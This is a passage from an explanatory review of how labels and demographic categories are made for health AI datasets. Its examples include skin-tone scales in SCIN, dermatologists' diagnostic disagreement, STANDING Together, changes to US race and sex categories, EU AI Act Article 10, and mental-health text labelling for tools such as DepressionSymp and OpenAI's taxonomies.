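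SCIN also has gaps. About 38 contributions (1.4%) showed cancers or possible pre-cancers, too few for a serious test of cancer detection. Ward and colleagues also think chronic conditions are under-represented, because people who already have a diagnosis tend to search for treatment and outlook instead. Two-thirds of the contributors who stated their sex were women. The researchers did not select people by age, sex or skin colour, but they chose the search terms, and a different list would have produced a different mix.

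### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Dermatologists commonly describe skin with the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which was made to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. A person who always burns and never tans is type 1. The scale gives some indication of skin cancer risk, but it describes colour only indirectly, since two people with similar colouring may burn differently.

The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, describes the appearance of skin using ten shades. It was originally a set of colour cards to hold against the skin. It distinguishes more shades of dark skin than the Fitzpatrick scale does, which helps in testing whether a model can recognise a rash on dark skin. For advice about sunburn, the Fitzpatrick type is more relevant.

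In SCIN, only the contributors used either scale roughly as intended, by answering a question about how their skin reacts to sun. The dermatologists had to infer that reaction from a photograph, and the annotators had to match shades without knowing the lighting. But people's accounts of their burning and tanning are unreliable, according to a 1988 study that Ward and colleagues cite.

### Three sources for skin tone

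The table compares what contributors said about themselves with what dermatologists estimated, as percentages of each set of labels.

| Fitzpatrick type | Contributor's answer about sun | Self-reported | Dermatologists' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always burns, never tans | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Usually burns, lightly tans | 24.9 | 40.2 |
| 3 | Sometimes burns, tans evenly | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| 4 | Rarely burns, tans well | 19.6 | 13.6 |
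| 5 | Very rarely burns, easily tans | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 6 | Never burns, always tans | 6.6 | 0.6 |

Of SCIN's contributors, 16.4% reported having type 5 or 6 skin, while dermatologists estimated that 5.8% did. The figure for Fitzpatrick17k, one of the older collections, is 10.2%, so SCIN has a larger or smaller share of dark skin than Fitzpatrick17k depending on whose labels a researcher uses.

These totals don't measure agreement directly. Only half of the contributors answered the question, and people with darker skin may have been more willing to answer. But Ward and colleagues also compared the two labels image by image and found many differences. Some of these may not be mistakes. A person with light brown skin who rarely burns could reasonably choose type 4, while a dermatologist who sees only the colour chooses type 3.

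The two annotators who used the Monk scale labelled the same images, so their totals are easier to compare. The annotator in India used the lightest shade for 10.4% of images and the five darkest for 8.0%. The annotator in the United States used them for 4.1% and 3.8%. The totals alone show that the two disagreed on at least 13% of the images, and possibly many more. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to geography, but with two annotators per image, it could also come from personal habit or their screens.

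These differences affect checks for fairness. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher for Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 than for types 4 to 6. In SCIN, types 4 to 6 would include 36% of people by self-report but only 19% by the dermatologists' estimate, so the same model could appear more or less fair depending on which labels are used. Neither annotator put more than 1.2% of images in the three darkest Monk shades, which is at most about 60 contributions spread over many conditions. A closer check would require deliberately recruiting people with dark skin or collecting images in more countries.

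### How often dermatologists disagree

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used SCIN to measure how often dermatologists disagree over diagnoses. They compared each dermatologist with the two others who had reviewed the same case. The dermatologist's list of conditions shared at least one condition with a colleague's list 74% of the time, but the dermatologist's first choice matched the colleagues' combined first choice only 29% of the time.

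SCIN's public files list the three dermatologists' diagnoses together without recording who gave which. Dolphin and Knowles could work this out from the confidence ratings in 78 of the 318 cases that all three had considered clear enough to diagnose. The study covered those 78 cases, which were harder than average.

They also tested three low- to mid-priced AI models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the colleagues' first choice 29% of the time, as often as a dermatologist did. It shared a condition with at least one colleague 68% of the time, slightly less often than a dermatologist did. Adding the contributors' own reports to the photographs lowered Gemini's agreement on all four measures and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's on all four. With so few cases, some of this may be chance.

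Accuracy figures are hard to interpret when the dermatologists who set the reference answers disagree. In Rikhye's results for photographs taken by patients, dermatologists' top three diagnoses included the reference answer 95% of the time when the panel that set it was unanimous, compared with 73% when all three panel members disagreed. The second group of cases was presumably harder, but its reference answers were also less certain. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answers are uncertain enough, ordinary accuracy may not distinguish an expert from someone who labels at random.

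### Turning ranked lists into a distribution

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) propose a way to keep dermatologists' disagreement in the test. They distinguish annotation uncertainty from inherent uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling, for example when an annotator is inexperienced, and more annotators or better tools can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the photograph, which may not show enough to settle the diagnosis.

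Their simpler method has four steps:

1. It ranks each dermatologist's diagnoses by confidence. It ignores the ratings themselves, because one person's 4 may be another's 3.
2. It gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice ½ and a third choice ⅓, and tied conditions share a weight. It adds up each condition's weights and divides by the total. The results, called plausibilities, form a probability distribution over the conditions. SCIN combines its diagnoses in the same way.
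3. It draws 1,000 random variations on this distribution. In symbols, each comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters γλ, where λ stands for the plausibilities and γ for how far the tester trusts the dermatologists. A higher γ keeps the variations closer to the original.
4. It notes which condition comes first in each variation. A model's score for the case is the share of variations in which that condition is among the model's answers, and the average over all cases is the *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*.

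Google's earlier tests stopped after the second step and counted only the most plausible condition as correct, even though the models had learned from the whole distribution.

Suppose three dermatologists see a photograph of a dark red spot that could be a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma (a dangerous cancer).

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
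| A | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| B | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| C | Melanoma | Haemangioma |

A majority vote on the first choices makes haemangioma the label and leaves out melanoma. With the weights, haemangioma gets 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 and melanoma gets ½ + ½ + 1 = 2. Dividing by the total of 4.5 gives plausibilities of 0.56 and 0.44.

If γ is 9, close to the lowest value in the study, haemangioma comes first in 64% of the variations and melanoma in 36%. Three models would then receive these scores:

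| Model's answer | Majority vote | Uncertainty-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Haemangioma only | 1 | 0.64 |
| Melanoma only | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If γ is 90, the first two adjusted scores become about 0.86 and 0.14. With unlimited trust they become 1 and 0, the same as the vote, although all three dermatologists considered melanoma possible. Trusting the experts more therefore makes this score less sensitive to their doubts. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a stricter metric, *set accuracy*, which measures whether a model's top two or three conditions are the same as the most plausible two or three.

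### How much the scores changed

Stutz and colleagues tested four models on 1,939 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii, each labelled by at least three dermatologists. In at least a quarter of the cases, the most plausible condition often changed between versions of the answer key. A model's accuracy varied by up to 4% depending on the version used. Scoring against a single answer typically overestimated accuracy. Set accuracy was much lower than ordinary accuracy and changed which model came out best, so a developer's choice of model could depend on the measure.

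One real case resembles the example. In lists from six dermatologists, haemangioma ranked narrowly above melanoma. Two models each listed three conditions, including haemangioma, so both would have counted as correct under the older test. Only the second model also listed melanoma, and its adjusted score was 0.99, compared with 0.52 for the first. Under another way of modelling the rankings, the second model scored 1 and the first scored 0.70.

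Better labelling might not remove much of this uncertainty. Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most disputed cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The review was informal, but it suggests that taking a majority vote often hides real doubt instead of correcting an error.

The method can't recover doubts that nobody recorded. Roughly 4,300 of SCIN's contributions had only one dermatologist reviewer, so each distribution shows how unsure that reviewer was, but not whether a second would have agreed.

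### Acting on one answer

One argument for using a single diagnosis is that a doctor has to decide what to do, and can't treat a patient for 56% haemangioma and 44% melanoma. On this view, experts should agree on one diagnosis, and the model should be tested against it.

A doctor has to choose one action, which is different from choosing one diagnosis. If the label is haemangioma, the obvious action is to reassure the patient. But if melanoma is also plausible, the doctor should arrange a biopsy, even though haemangioma is more likely. A test that accepts only haemangioma gives no credit to a model that would have prompted the biopsy. When the dispute is between two rashes with the same treatment, the doctor may not need to resolve it.

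Stutz and colleagues tried to relate the labels more closely to decisions about care by grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk. This reduced the uncertainty on average, but many cases still had plausible diagnoses in more than one risk group. High-risk cases also had fewer annotators on average than low-risk ones, although their annotators named more distinct conditions. A project with a limited budget would do better to seek extra opinions on the high-risk cases.

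A model can also report uncertainty to the doctor. Gitau argues that it should decline to classify ambiguous cases and refer them to an expert. It could instead report a set of conditions that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. But Stutz (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that such sets are too narrow when developers tune them on voted labels. Sets meant to cover the experts' diagnoses 72% of the time fell short by an average of 10%, and tuning them on the full distribution of diagnoses removed the shortfall. An unlikely condition in second or third place on a longer list can also confuse or frighten a patient.

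The objection applies more strongly to the numbers, because the weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ are a convention. A plausibility of 0.44 does not mean that 44% of such patients have melanoma, which only biopsies could establish. There is also no agreed value for γ, so a developer could pick the one that makes its model look best. That is a good reason to report results for several values, as Stutz and colleagues do. Patients could help decide how plausible a melanoma must be before a doctor orders a biopsy, as with referrals for eye disease, but SCIN's menus did not include that question.

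## Race, sex and gender fields: an international consensus and its limits

The number of people with dark skin in SCIN depended on who assigned the labels. Race, ethnicity, sex and gender fields in other health datasets can have a similar problem, although they look like simple facts. Somebody decided which options to print on the hospital's form, whether the patient or a receptionist would select them, and which categories to merge before releasing the data.

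Race, sex and gender fields can be inputs to a model, as when a stroke risk calculator includes the patient's sex. They also define the groups in which developers check whether a model works equally well. A model can fail this check without using the field as an input. For example, the model that predicted medical costs did not use race, and researchers could show its racial bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

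Race is especially contentious as an input. Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, object that developers often treat race as a sign of biological difference, when it is a social category that affects health through how people live and how others treat them. There are exceptions, such as the gene for sickle cell disease, which is more common in people with sub-Saharan African ancestry. A developer can therefore have good reason to leave race out of a model's inputs and still need it to test the model.

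### How "other" hides a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 people who have a disease.

| Group | People with the disease | Cases found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| Second group | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Third group | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 908 | 91% |

A developer who sees only the overall figure of 91% can't tell that the model misses most cases in the third group. If the dataset merges the two smaller groups into "other", the model finds 80 of their 100 cases. The developer then sees a moderate gap but can't tell that one group accounts for nearly all of it. If the hospital's form instead counts the third group as part of the largest, the model finds 836 of the 920 cases in that combined group, or 91%, and the developer no longer sees a gap.

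With only twenty patients, the true figure for the third group could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even 60% would be a serious failure. This is the same problem as the collapsed lungs without a chest drain, except that finding the subgroup doesn't take a radiologist, because the patients could have reported their own group if the form had included the option.

### How STANDING Together reached 29 recommendations

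STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham in England, wrote guidance on documenting and using health datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Beginning in December 2021, the team reviewed existing standards, surveyed people who work with health data and drafted 30 items. It then used the Delphi method, in which a panel votes and comments on drafts, then votes again on revised versions.

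| Stage | Date | Voters | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online round 1 | September–October 2022 | 194 | 30 |
| Online round 2 | November–December 2022 | 106 | The same 30, revised |
| Online round 3 | April–May 2023 | 71 | One new item from a public consultation |
| Meeting in Birmingham | June 2023 | 26 | Those 31 and one more |

The meeting rejected three of the 32 items, leaving 29. The online voters came from 25 countries. On average over the three rounds, 31% were computer or data scientists, 21% were healthcare professionals, 16% were members of the public and 8% worked in policy, regulation or law. The project's larger figures of more than 350 people and 58 countries also cover interviews with 28 dataset experts, a group of 34 international advisers and the public consultation. The country count includes people who only looked at the drafts on the project's website.

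The voting rules gave the meeting far more power than the online rounds. Online, an item was dropped only if at least 75% of voters chose to exclude it, and none was. At the meeting, an item needed 70% support to be kept. If all 26 people voted, eight could block an item that most of the online panel had accepted. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired survey respondents may have approved items without much thought and that forceful speakers can dominate a meeting. They tried to reduce the second risk by encouraging quieter participants to speak and by showing everyone the earlier anonymous results.

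The main disagreement was over how much to ask of people who build datasets. They wanted flexibility and little extra work, while others wanted specific targets for a long list of risks. The result was a set of principles, which regulators or funders can make compulsory.

The team was funded to work on inequities related to race and ethnicity, but its advisers and participants came from places where other divisions, such as caste or tribe, matter more. It therefore changed its plan and set no fixed list of groups. Under the recommendations, developers have to identify "contextualised groups of interest", meaning people who share characteristics linked to worse health outcomes in the setting where the model will be used. This avoids applying British or American categories elsewhere, but leaves the choice of groups to the developer.

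### What the recommendations require of a category

Eighteen items are for dataset curators, who assemble and release the data, and 11 are for those who use the data to build or test a model. Several items deal directly with who chose the categories.

| Decision | What the team should document |
|---|---|
| Combining sources | How it grouped populations and changed demographic codes |
| Describing groups | Why it chose these groups and categories, and which expected groups are missing |
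| Recording a person's attributes | Where the information came from, and how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" |
| Labelling | "Who decided what labels to include, what they were called", and which labels carry a high risk of bias |
| Testing the model | Results for groups named in advance, followed by a search for problems in other groups |

Alderman and colleagues want people to report their own attributes wherever possible. When curators merge categories, it is good practice to release the original entries too, so that later researchers can separate the groups combined under "other". The labelling item would have required the fracture team to record who classified recovering patients as failures, and the developer of the cost model to flag cost as a proxy.

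Recording more detail can put people at risk. In some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution, and a rare combination of attributes can identify a person even without a name. In these cases, curators can protect people by publishing totals for each group instead of individual records. Outside researchers then cannot test a model on the group, because totals do not show which patients belong to it.

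The greater weakness is that a team can follow the documentation items without improving the dataset. A curator who merges 12 small ethnic groups into "other" and explains why has done what the guidance requires. Alderman and colleagues say that a team's inability to meet a recommendation should not count against the dataset if the team documents it openly. This encourages honesty, but it means a hospital cannot take compliance as evidence that a product works for its patients. The items for developers are stricter, since a developer who finds uneven performance must report the clinical risk and plan how to reduce it. Even these items set no minimum number of patients per group, so a developer could comply by reporting a result based on five people.

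### Patients on the project

Two patients were co-investigators, and a committee of 12 members of the public met every three months. Committee members helped design the voting process, tested the surveys before each round, and checked that the wording was respectful and clear. *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024) is the members' own account, written with some of the project's researchers. One member said "we weren't here just for decoration", and the record supports this, since the members joined early enough to influence the procedure as well as the text. In Delgado's terms, their role was closer to collaboration than to consultation.

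The committee had less weight in the final vote. Three of the 26 people at the Birmingham meeting represented it, too few to block an item on their own, although the organisers also invited other patients.

The project paid committee members for their time at the meeting and gave them short explanations of how AI is trained and how bias arises. Each member could also ask a named researcher questions. One member saw a drawback in this arrangement, because the public members had to notice for themselves what they did not know. Most of the work took place online and in English, which made it easier for some people to take part and excluded others.

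### The Healthsheet and its uptake

Many of the documentation items came from an earlier questionnaire, *Healthsheet*, which Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted for health data from a general form called Datasheets for Datasets. They interviewed 21 experts in fields such as medicine, law, ethics and machine learning, and tried the questionnaire on three public datasets. Two of them, Rostamzadeh and Heller, later helped write the STANDING Together recommendations.

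The interviews are good evidence that users know little about the categories they are given. One expert could not tell whether "sex" in a dataset meant sex at birth or the gender a person identified with, and needed long exchanges with the supplier to find out. Another noted that definitions of a heart attack can leave out women and people from ethnic minorities, depending on whether they rely on symptoms or blood tests. Rostamzadeh and colleagues add that the most widely used disability score for multiple sclerosis was devised for men in American army hospitals during the Second World War. A sex column would not reveal this problem, because the bias is in the outcome the model learns to predict. None of the experts spoke as a patient.

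In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of guidance. They split the 18 STANDING Together documentation items into 51 pieces of information and looked for each one in five existing forms.

| | Healthsheet | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 83 questions in 11 sections | 18 principles for curators and 11 for users |
| Basis | 21 expert interviews and three test datasets | Review, survey, four rounds of voting and consultations |
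| Public involvement | None described among the interviewees | Co-investigators, a committee and voters |
| Share of the 51 pieces covered | 29 (57%) | All, by definition |

The Healthsheet did best of the five forms, but none of them covered the bias that labelling can introduce. The researchers used STANDING Together as the standard to meet, and they had to judge when two differently worded questions covered the same information.

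Hardly anyone fills in these forms for health data. Heinke and colleagues searched papers and the code-sharing site GitHub and found documentation for 254 datasets of all kinds, only two of which had a Healthsheet. Of the works citing the Datasheets paper, they could check 1,332, and fewer than 5% of those contained or mentioned a completed datasheet. The searches date from March to September 2024 and missed any documents that companies keep private, so actual use may be somewhat higher.

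The effort required helps to explain this. More than 15 people spent over two months completing a Healthsheet for a diabetes dataset that Heinke and colleagues worked on. Curators do this work, while most of the benefit goes to later users of the data. In a small survey by the same team, every data user who assessed the Healthsheet found it useful or very useful. One of Rostamzadeh's interviewees said there were no good incentives to give people credit for the work.

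STANDING Together is too recent for similar figures. According to the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI*, guidance from Britain's Medical Research Council and from the British and Australian medical device regulators includes the recommendations. Inclusion in guidance falls short of routine use. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, write that much work on adoption remains and that teams lack tools to help them apply the guidance. This assessment is fairly candid, since Laws helped lead the project. A funder could change the incentives quickly by paying for the documentation and withholding the last part of a grant until the documentation is finished.

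### Who takes part in health AI design

Even with a better form, whoever fills it in still chooses the categories. Parker and colleagues reviewed research in which people outside the research team helped design health AI, and checked whether racially minoritised groups were involved. They use this term, rather than "minorities", to stress that society pushes these groups to the margins. Their search of a large computing library returned 167 papers, of which 14 dealt with both health equity and collaborative design. They added 11 related papers for context.

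They found that this research rarely focused on racial equity. Most projects met participants only once. Researchers seldom reported what participants already knew about AI or whether anyone had explained it to them, a difficulty the STANDING Together member also raised. Nine of the papers reported research with people on health equity, and only two of those brought participants together in groups. The others used methods such as individual interviews, which give people little chance to compare experiences and notice a shared problem.

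Parker and colleagues argue that inviting people is not enough, because participants may not bring up injustice unless someone raises it, as happened in workshops they cite on creative AI tools. They also warn against asking one Black participant, for example, to speak for all Black patients. They say researchers should instead recruit people who differ in gender, income, disability and other respects, teach and learn from them, and keep working with them for months or years. They add that the community must be free to decide that AI is the wrong tool.

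Parker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people can contribute: datasets and models, the features of an application, and the priorities and rules for the whole field. The lowest level includes the choice of columns. In one project they praise, researchers worked with community organisations on housing insecurity. If a dataset has a column for race but none for housing, researchers can find that a model serves Black patients badly but have no clue why. People with insecure housing are well placed to point out the missing column.

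The review is more convincing about the gap than about the remedy. It mainly covered one computing library, so it may have missed projects published in medical or public health journals. Parker and colleagues present their eight strategies as a starting point for others to test with minoritised communities. They base their case for long partnerships largely on experience in public health, where community involvement has a much longer history. They also expect early advice to save money because mistakes cost more to fix later. That seems plausible for a missing column, since the data are hard to collect after patients have left.

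### Official race and ethnicity categories

Hospitals rarely invent their demographic boxes. They tend to copy the government's, so officials can influence thousands of datasets that they will never see.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data. Its 1997 standard had one question about Hispanic or Latino ethnicity and another about race, with five options. In March 2024 OMB replaced them with a single question that lets people tick any of seven boxes: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. Agencies must normally also collect data on more detailed groups, such as Chinese or Vietnamese.

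The old standard counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, which is how the third group in the example above disappears. OMB also found that many Latino people did not recognise themselves in the race options. Medical Xpress' *US government revises race, ethnicity data collection standards* (2024), a notice about an expert discussion of the change, says the revision makes marginalised communities visible in federal data for the first time. Some Afro-Latino groups objected to the single question because they feared that people who are both Black and Latino would tick only the Latino box and so not be counted as Black.

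Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025 OMB gave them six more months, and that December its chief statistician said that the Trump administration was reviewing the revision. In the meantime, developers will have to work with a mix of old and new records. "White" covers fewer people under the new standard, so a model's accuracy for White patients could change because of the new form rather than the model itself.

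Britain is also reconsidering its response options. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has published an evaluation of groups that asked for their own option. Options for Jewish, Kurdish, Latin American, Sikh, Somali and Ukrainian people qualified for the next stage, as did a proposal to separate Gypsies from Irish Travellers. That stage, planned for autumn 2026, will examine whether the public finds the options acceptable, and only those rated "green" can go further. Public opinion about a census-style question may therefore partly determine whether researchers can check how a model performs on Somali patients.

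The Royal Statistical Society wants a more thorough review. It objects that the current list treats Indian and Pakistani as ethnicities but Polish and Romanian as nationalities, and that people from western Asia may end up under "white", "Asian" or "other". The classification also does not adequately identify Sikhs and Jews, who are legally recognised as ethnic groups. The Government Analysis Function's *Review of ethnicity harmonised standard* found that some people feel marginalised by having to choose "Other". They may skip the question next time, which would provide even less information than a vague answer.

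No list of categories can satisfy everyone, and each added category leaves fewer people in the others. But researchers can merge small groups later, as they can with PadChest's detailed labels, so a hospital that can keep the records safe should collect more detail than it expects to publish.

### From "gender" to "sex" in American datasets

A government can also change what existing data appear to mean. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that defined sex as a person's unchangeable biological classification as male or female. It required agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender" and to stop requesting gender identity on their forms. Freilich and Kesselheim compared archived and current versions of 232 federal health datasets. They reported in *The Lancet* in July 2025 that 114 had been substantially altered since the order, 106 of them by replacing the word "gender"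 with "sex". Few of the datasets carried a note of the change.

The order's stated aim was to protect women and restore biological accuracy to government language. Recording sex is medically reasonable because sex affects the risk of many diseases and the normal range of some blood tests. A dataset that records only gender can mislead a model about both. But answers to a question about gender are still data about gender after the heading is changed to "sex".

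A transgender man may have answered "male" when a clinic asked for his gender. Under the new heading, his record lists his sex as male. A model that uses the column to select patients for cervical screening could leave him out, although he may still have a cervix. Most patients would give the same answer for sex and gender, so these errors would barely change the model's average accuracy. They would fall on a small group that the dataset no longer identifies.

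Critics objected to the secrecy of the changes as well as the wording, because researchers who had downloaded the same dataset in different months could no longer be sure that a column meant the same thing. A federal judge ruled in July 2025 that agencies had acted unlawfully when they took health web pages and datasets offline to comply with the order, but the ruling did not strike down the order. STANDING Together's recommendations would require curators to explain changes to a column, but they do not bind the government. The safest solution for a medical dataset is to keep separate columns for sex at birth and gender, together with the exact questions that patients answered.

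### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some of this documentation a legal duty. Article 10 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that need an outside body's approval under EU rules. Companies must collect, label, clean and combine their training and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct those biases.

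The duty to state assumptions could expose a poor proxy. A company that used medical costs to measure need would have to state that it assumed the two were equivalent, and a regulator could challenge that assumption. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended to be used on and, as far as possible, free of errors. But Article 10 does not list ethnic groups to test or require companies to involve patients in choosing the categories. STANDING Together is more specific about who made each decision, but it is voluntary.

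The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, mainly because the technical standards companies need were late. The next month it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules would not apply directly. The Commission and manufacturers argue that devices already face strict safety rules and that two overlapping systems add cost without much benefit. Opponents reply that the existing device rules contain much less about bias in data, so patients would lose a protection before it took effect.

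Article 10 also tries to help companies like the one in the Copenhagen study, which could not use the data it needed to check for unfairness. EU privacy law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin and health. The Act lets companies process such information to find and correct bias if no other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would do. They must restrict access to it, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Privacy advocates worry that even a narrow exception encourages companies to gather more sensitive records. The exception also helps only where the records exist. French hospitals do not routinely record ethnicity, so a company that wants to test its model on their patients would usually have no ethnicity data to use.

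## Mental-health text: forum membership, practitioners' symptoms and a company's risk categories

People describe their moods, medication and worst thoughts on public forums such as Reddit, and researchers train models on these posts to find people at risk of depression or suicide. These models could reach people who have never asked for help. But the posts don't come with diagnoses, so the researchers have to decide which writers count as ill.

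*Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviews 136 journal articles on such models. Nearly half dealt with common problems such as depression and anxiety, and over a quarter with suicide or self-harm. The table shows where the labels came from.

| Source of the labels | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform signals, such as the forum, a hashtag, a keyword or the user's self-description | 104 | 76.5% |
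| Software combined with human checks | 19 | 14.0% |
| Questionnaires | 7 | 5.1% |
| Clinical or administrative records | 6 | 4.4% |

The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so the shares could be different for the whole field.

### What a model learns from forum membership

In the simplest version, a researcher labels every post from a depression forum "depressed" and every post from a cooking forum "healthy". Nobody has to read the posts, so the dataset can be enormous. The model learns any wording that separates the two groups. Some of it will reflect low mood, but the names of antidepressants and the forum's own slang separate the groups just as well. This method also labels a husband "depressed" if he asks the depression forum how to help his wife, and a depressed person "healthy" if they post only recipes.

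Suppose 700 of 1,000 people on the depression forum have depression, and so do 100 of 1,000 people on the cooking forum. A model that always identifies the right forum is 100% accurate against its labels. But it wrongly flags 300 people as depressed and misses 100 who are, so it is right about only 80% of the 2,000. The 100 it misses don't discuss depression in public, and screening may help them most.

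He and colleagues similarly conclude from the studies they reviewed that good performance mostly shows that a model can separate groups defined by the platform, and gives little evidence about diagnosis. They also worry that these labels confuse distress with mental disorder, and would rather use the models to follow trends in whole populations than to label individuals. This is safer for individuals, but the labels still have the same flaw. If a celebrity's interview gets more people talking about depression, the model's output could show a rise in depression itself. Clinical records are better evidence, but they cover only people whose illness a doctor has recorded.

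### How DepressionSymp's makers labelled 1,000 posts

DepressionSymp is a language model that sorts a person's own words into categories so that a therapist can read them before a first session. Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani designed it at Lancaster University with 14 mental health practitioners and describe the process in *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (2026).

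Alotaibi and colleagues also started from a platform label. Their source was CounselChat, a public collection of Reddit posts already sorted into five topics. They picked 1,000 posts at random from the 114,081 under "depression", about a third each from short, medium and long posts. The lead researcher, who was not a mental health practitioner, discarded 61 that were off topic, such as adverts, and annotated the other 939. The team explains that clinicians are hard to recruit for so large a job.

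To limit personal judgement, the researcher followed the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and LIWC-22, a program that sorts words into groups such as negative emotion, work and death. The scheme's five categories were symptoms, risk (mainly suicidal thoughts), time, lifestyle and medical conditions.

The team chose GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, because newer ones restricted training on text about self-harm, and trained it on 665 of the posts. On 180 test posts, the model scored 0.91 out of 1 for word overlap with the lead researcher's annotations, up from 0.60 before training. This is a weak test of clinical validity because it compares the model's output with one non-clinician's annotations, and an output that dropped the "not" from "I am not suicidal" could still score well.

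### What the practitioners objected to

In February 2025, six practitioners each spent 90 minutes online with the researchers. They marked up five posts on their own before seeing the model's output for the same posts. They agreed with much of that output, and several said the model had found symptoms they had missed.

The practitioners objected mainly to the "lifestyle" category. The model put money problems, failing grades and dropped hobbies there, as background facts about the person's life, but the practitioners read them as indirect signs of depression. Some wanted suicidal thoughts to appear under symptoms as well as risk.

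The practitioners also judged severity differently from the researchers, who had counted five symptoms as mild depression, six or seven as moderate, and more than seven as severe. One practitioner said that four or five symptoms could be a severe case if the person was also lonely. Another took repeated expressions of hopelessness as a sign of severity, but the model sometimes merged repeated phrases into one entry.

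The practitioners sometimes disagreed. Two said that fleeting suicidal thoughts do not always mean high risk, while another urged caution even when the person has no plan. Each met the researchers alone, so they had no chance to discuss their differences.

### Changes in the second version

The practitioners proposed eight kinds of symptom to replace the old division between symptoms and lifestyle, and the researchers adopted all eight. The table compares this proposal with their other requests.

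| Request | Concerns | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Treat withdrawal, money problems and life changes as symptoms | Categories | Eight new categories, plus risk and medical conditions |
| Judge severity by context, not by a count | Categories | No new severity scale reported |
| Ask the client about daily tasks, coping, history and safety plans | Interface | Still a proposal |
| Highlight the words behind a severity rating in colour | Interface | No such feature reported |

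The reported changes affected the categories and how the model learned them, while the interface requests remained suggestions. The new list has no category for time, although every practitioner in the first round had noted how long the person's problems had lasted. Alotaibi and colleagues don't explain why they dropped it.

New categories made most of the old labels useless for training. The lead researcher relabelled only 30 posts, too few to retrain a model, so the team put up to 17 labelled examples in the instructions to an existing one. Using 17 examples left only 13 posts for testing. A workshop before the annotation would have taken six practitioners the same 90 minutes and might have saved the researcher from labelling more than 900 posts under a scheme the team then abandoned.

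Eight other practitioners reviewed the second version in August 2025, using 40 new posts. Many estimated, without measuring, that it was 80% to 95% similar to their own reading. They found the categories clearer but still distrusted the risk category. One said the summary would be trustworthy if it left risk out. The group suggested seven improvements. Five would change what the model records, for example by separating thoughts from plans and immediate intent, or risk to oneself from risk to others. The other two would show the sentence behind each warning and colour it red, amber or green. The team has not yet built or tested these improvements.

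All 14 participants were practitioners, and Alotaibi and colleagues do not report involving anyone for their own experience of depression. No one asked the people who wrote the posts before using their writing as data. They might have had views on whether debt is a symptom or a cause of their illness.

### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI needs mental-health categories for a more urgent purpose, because ChatGPT has to respond while the person is still in the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes three written guides, which the company calls taxonomies:

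- The first covers psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (an abnormally elated, overactive state) and other severe symptoms.
- The second covers suicide and self-harm.
- The third covers emotional reliance on AI, for instance when someone neglects real relationships for the chatbot.

Each guide explains what such conversations look like and which responses are good or bad. OpenAI chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

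More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety or giving general advice. OpenAI does not say how many worked on the definitions. It says it defines the problem and begins to measure it before reviewing its definitions with outside experts. It also says the clinicians "validated our areas of focus", which suggests that OpenAI had already picked those areas.

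When clinicians rated the same response as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If the two ratings were equally common, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. OpenAI calls the agreement fair, which seems right. On roughly a quarter of comparisons, then, the company had to train its model towards one clinician's view and away from another's.

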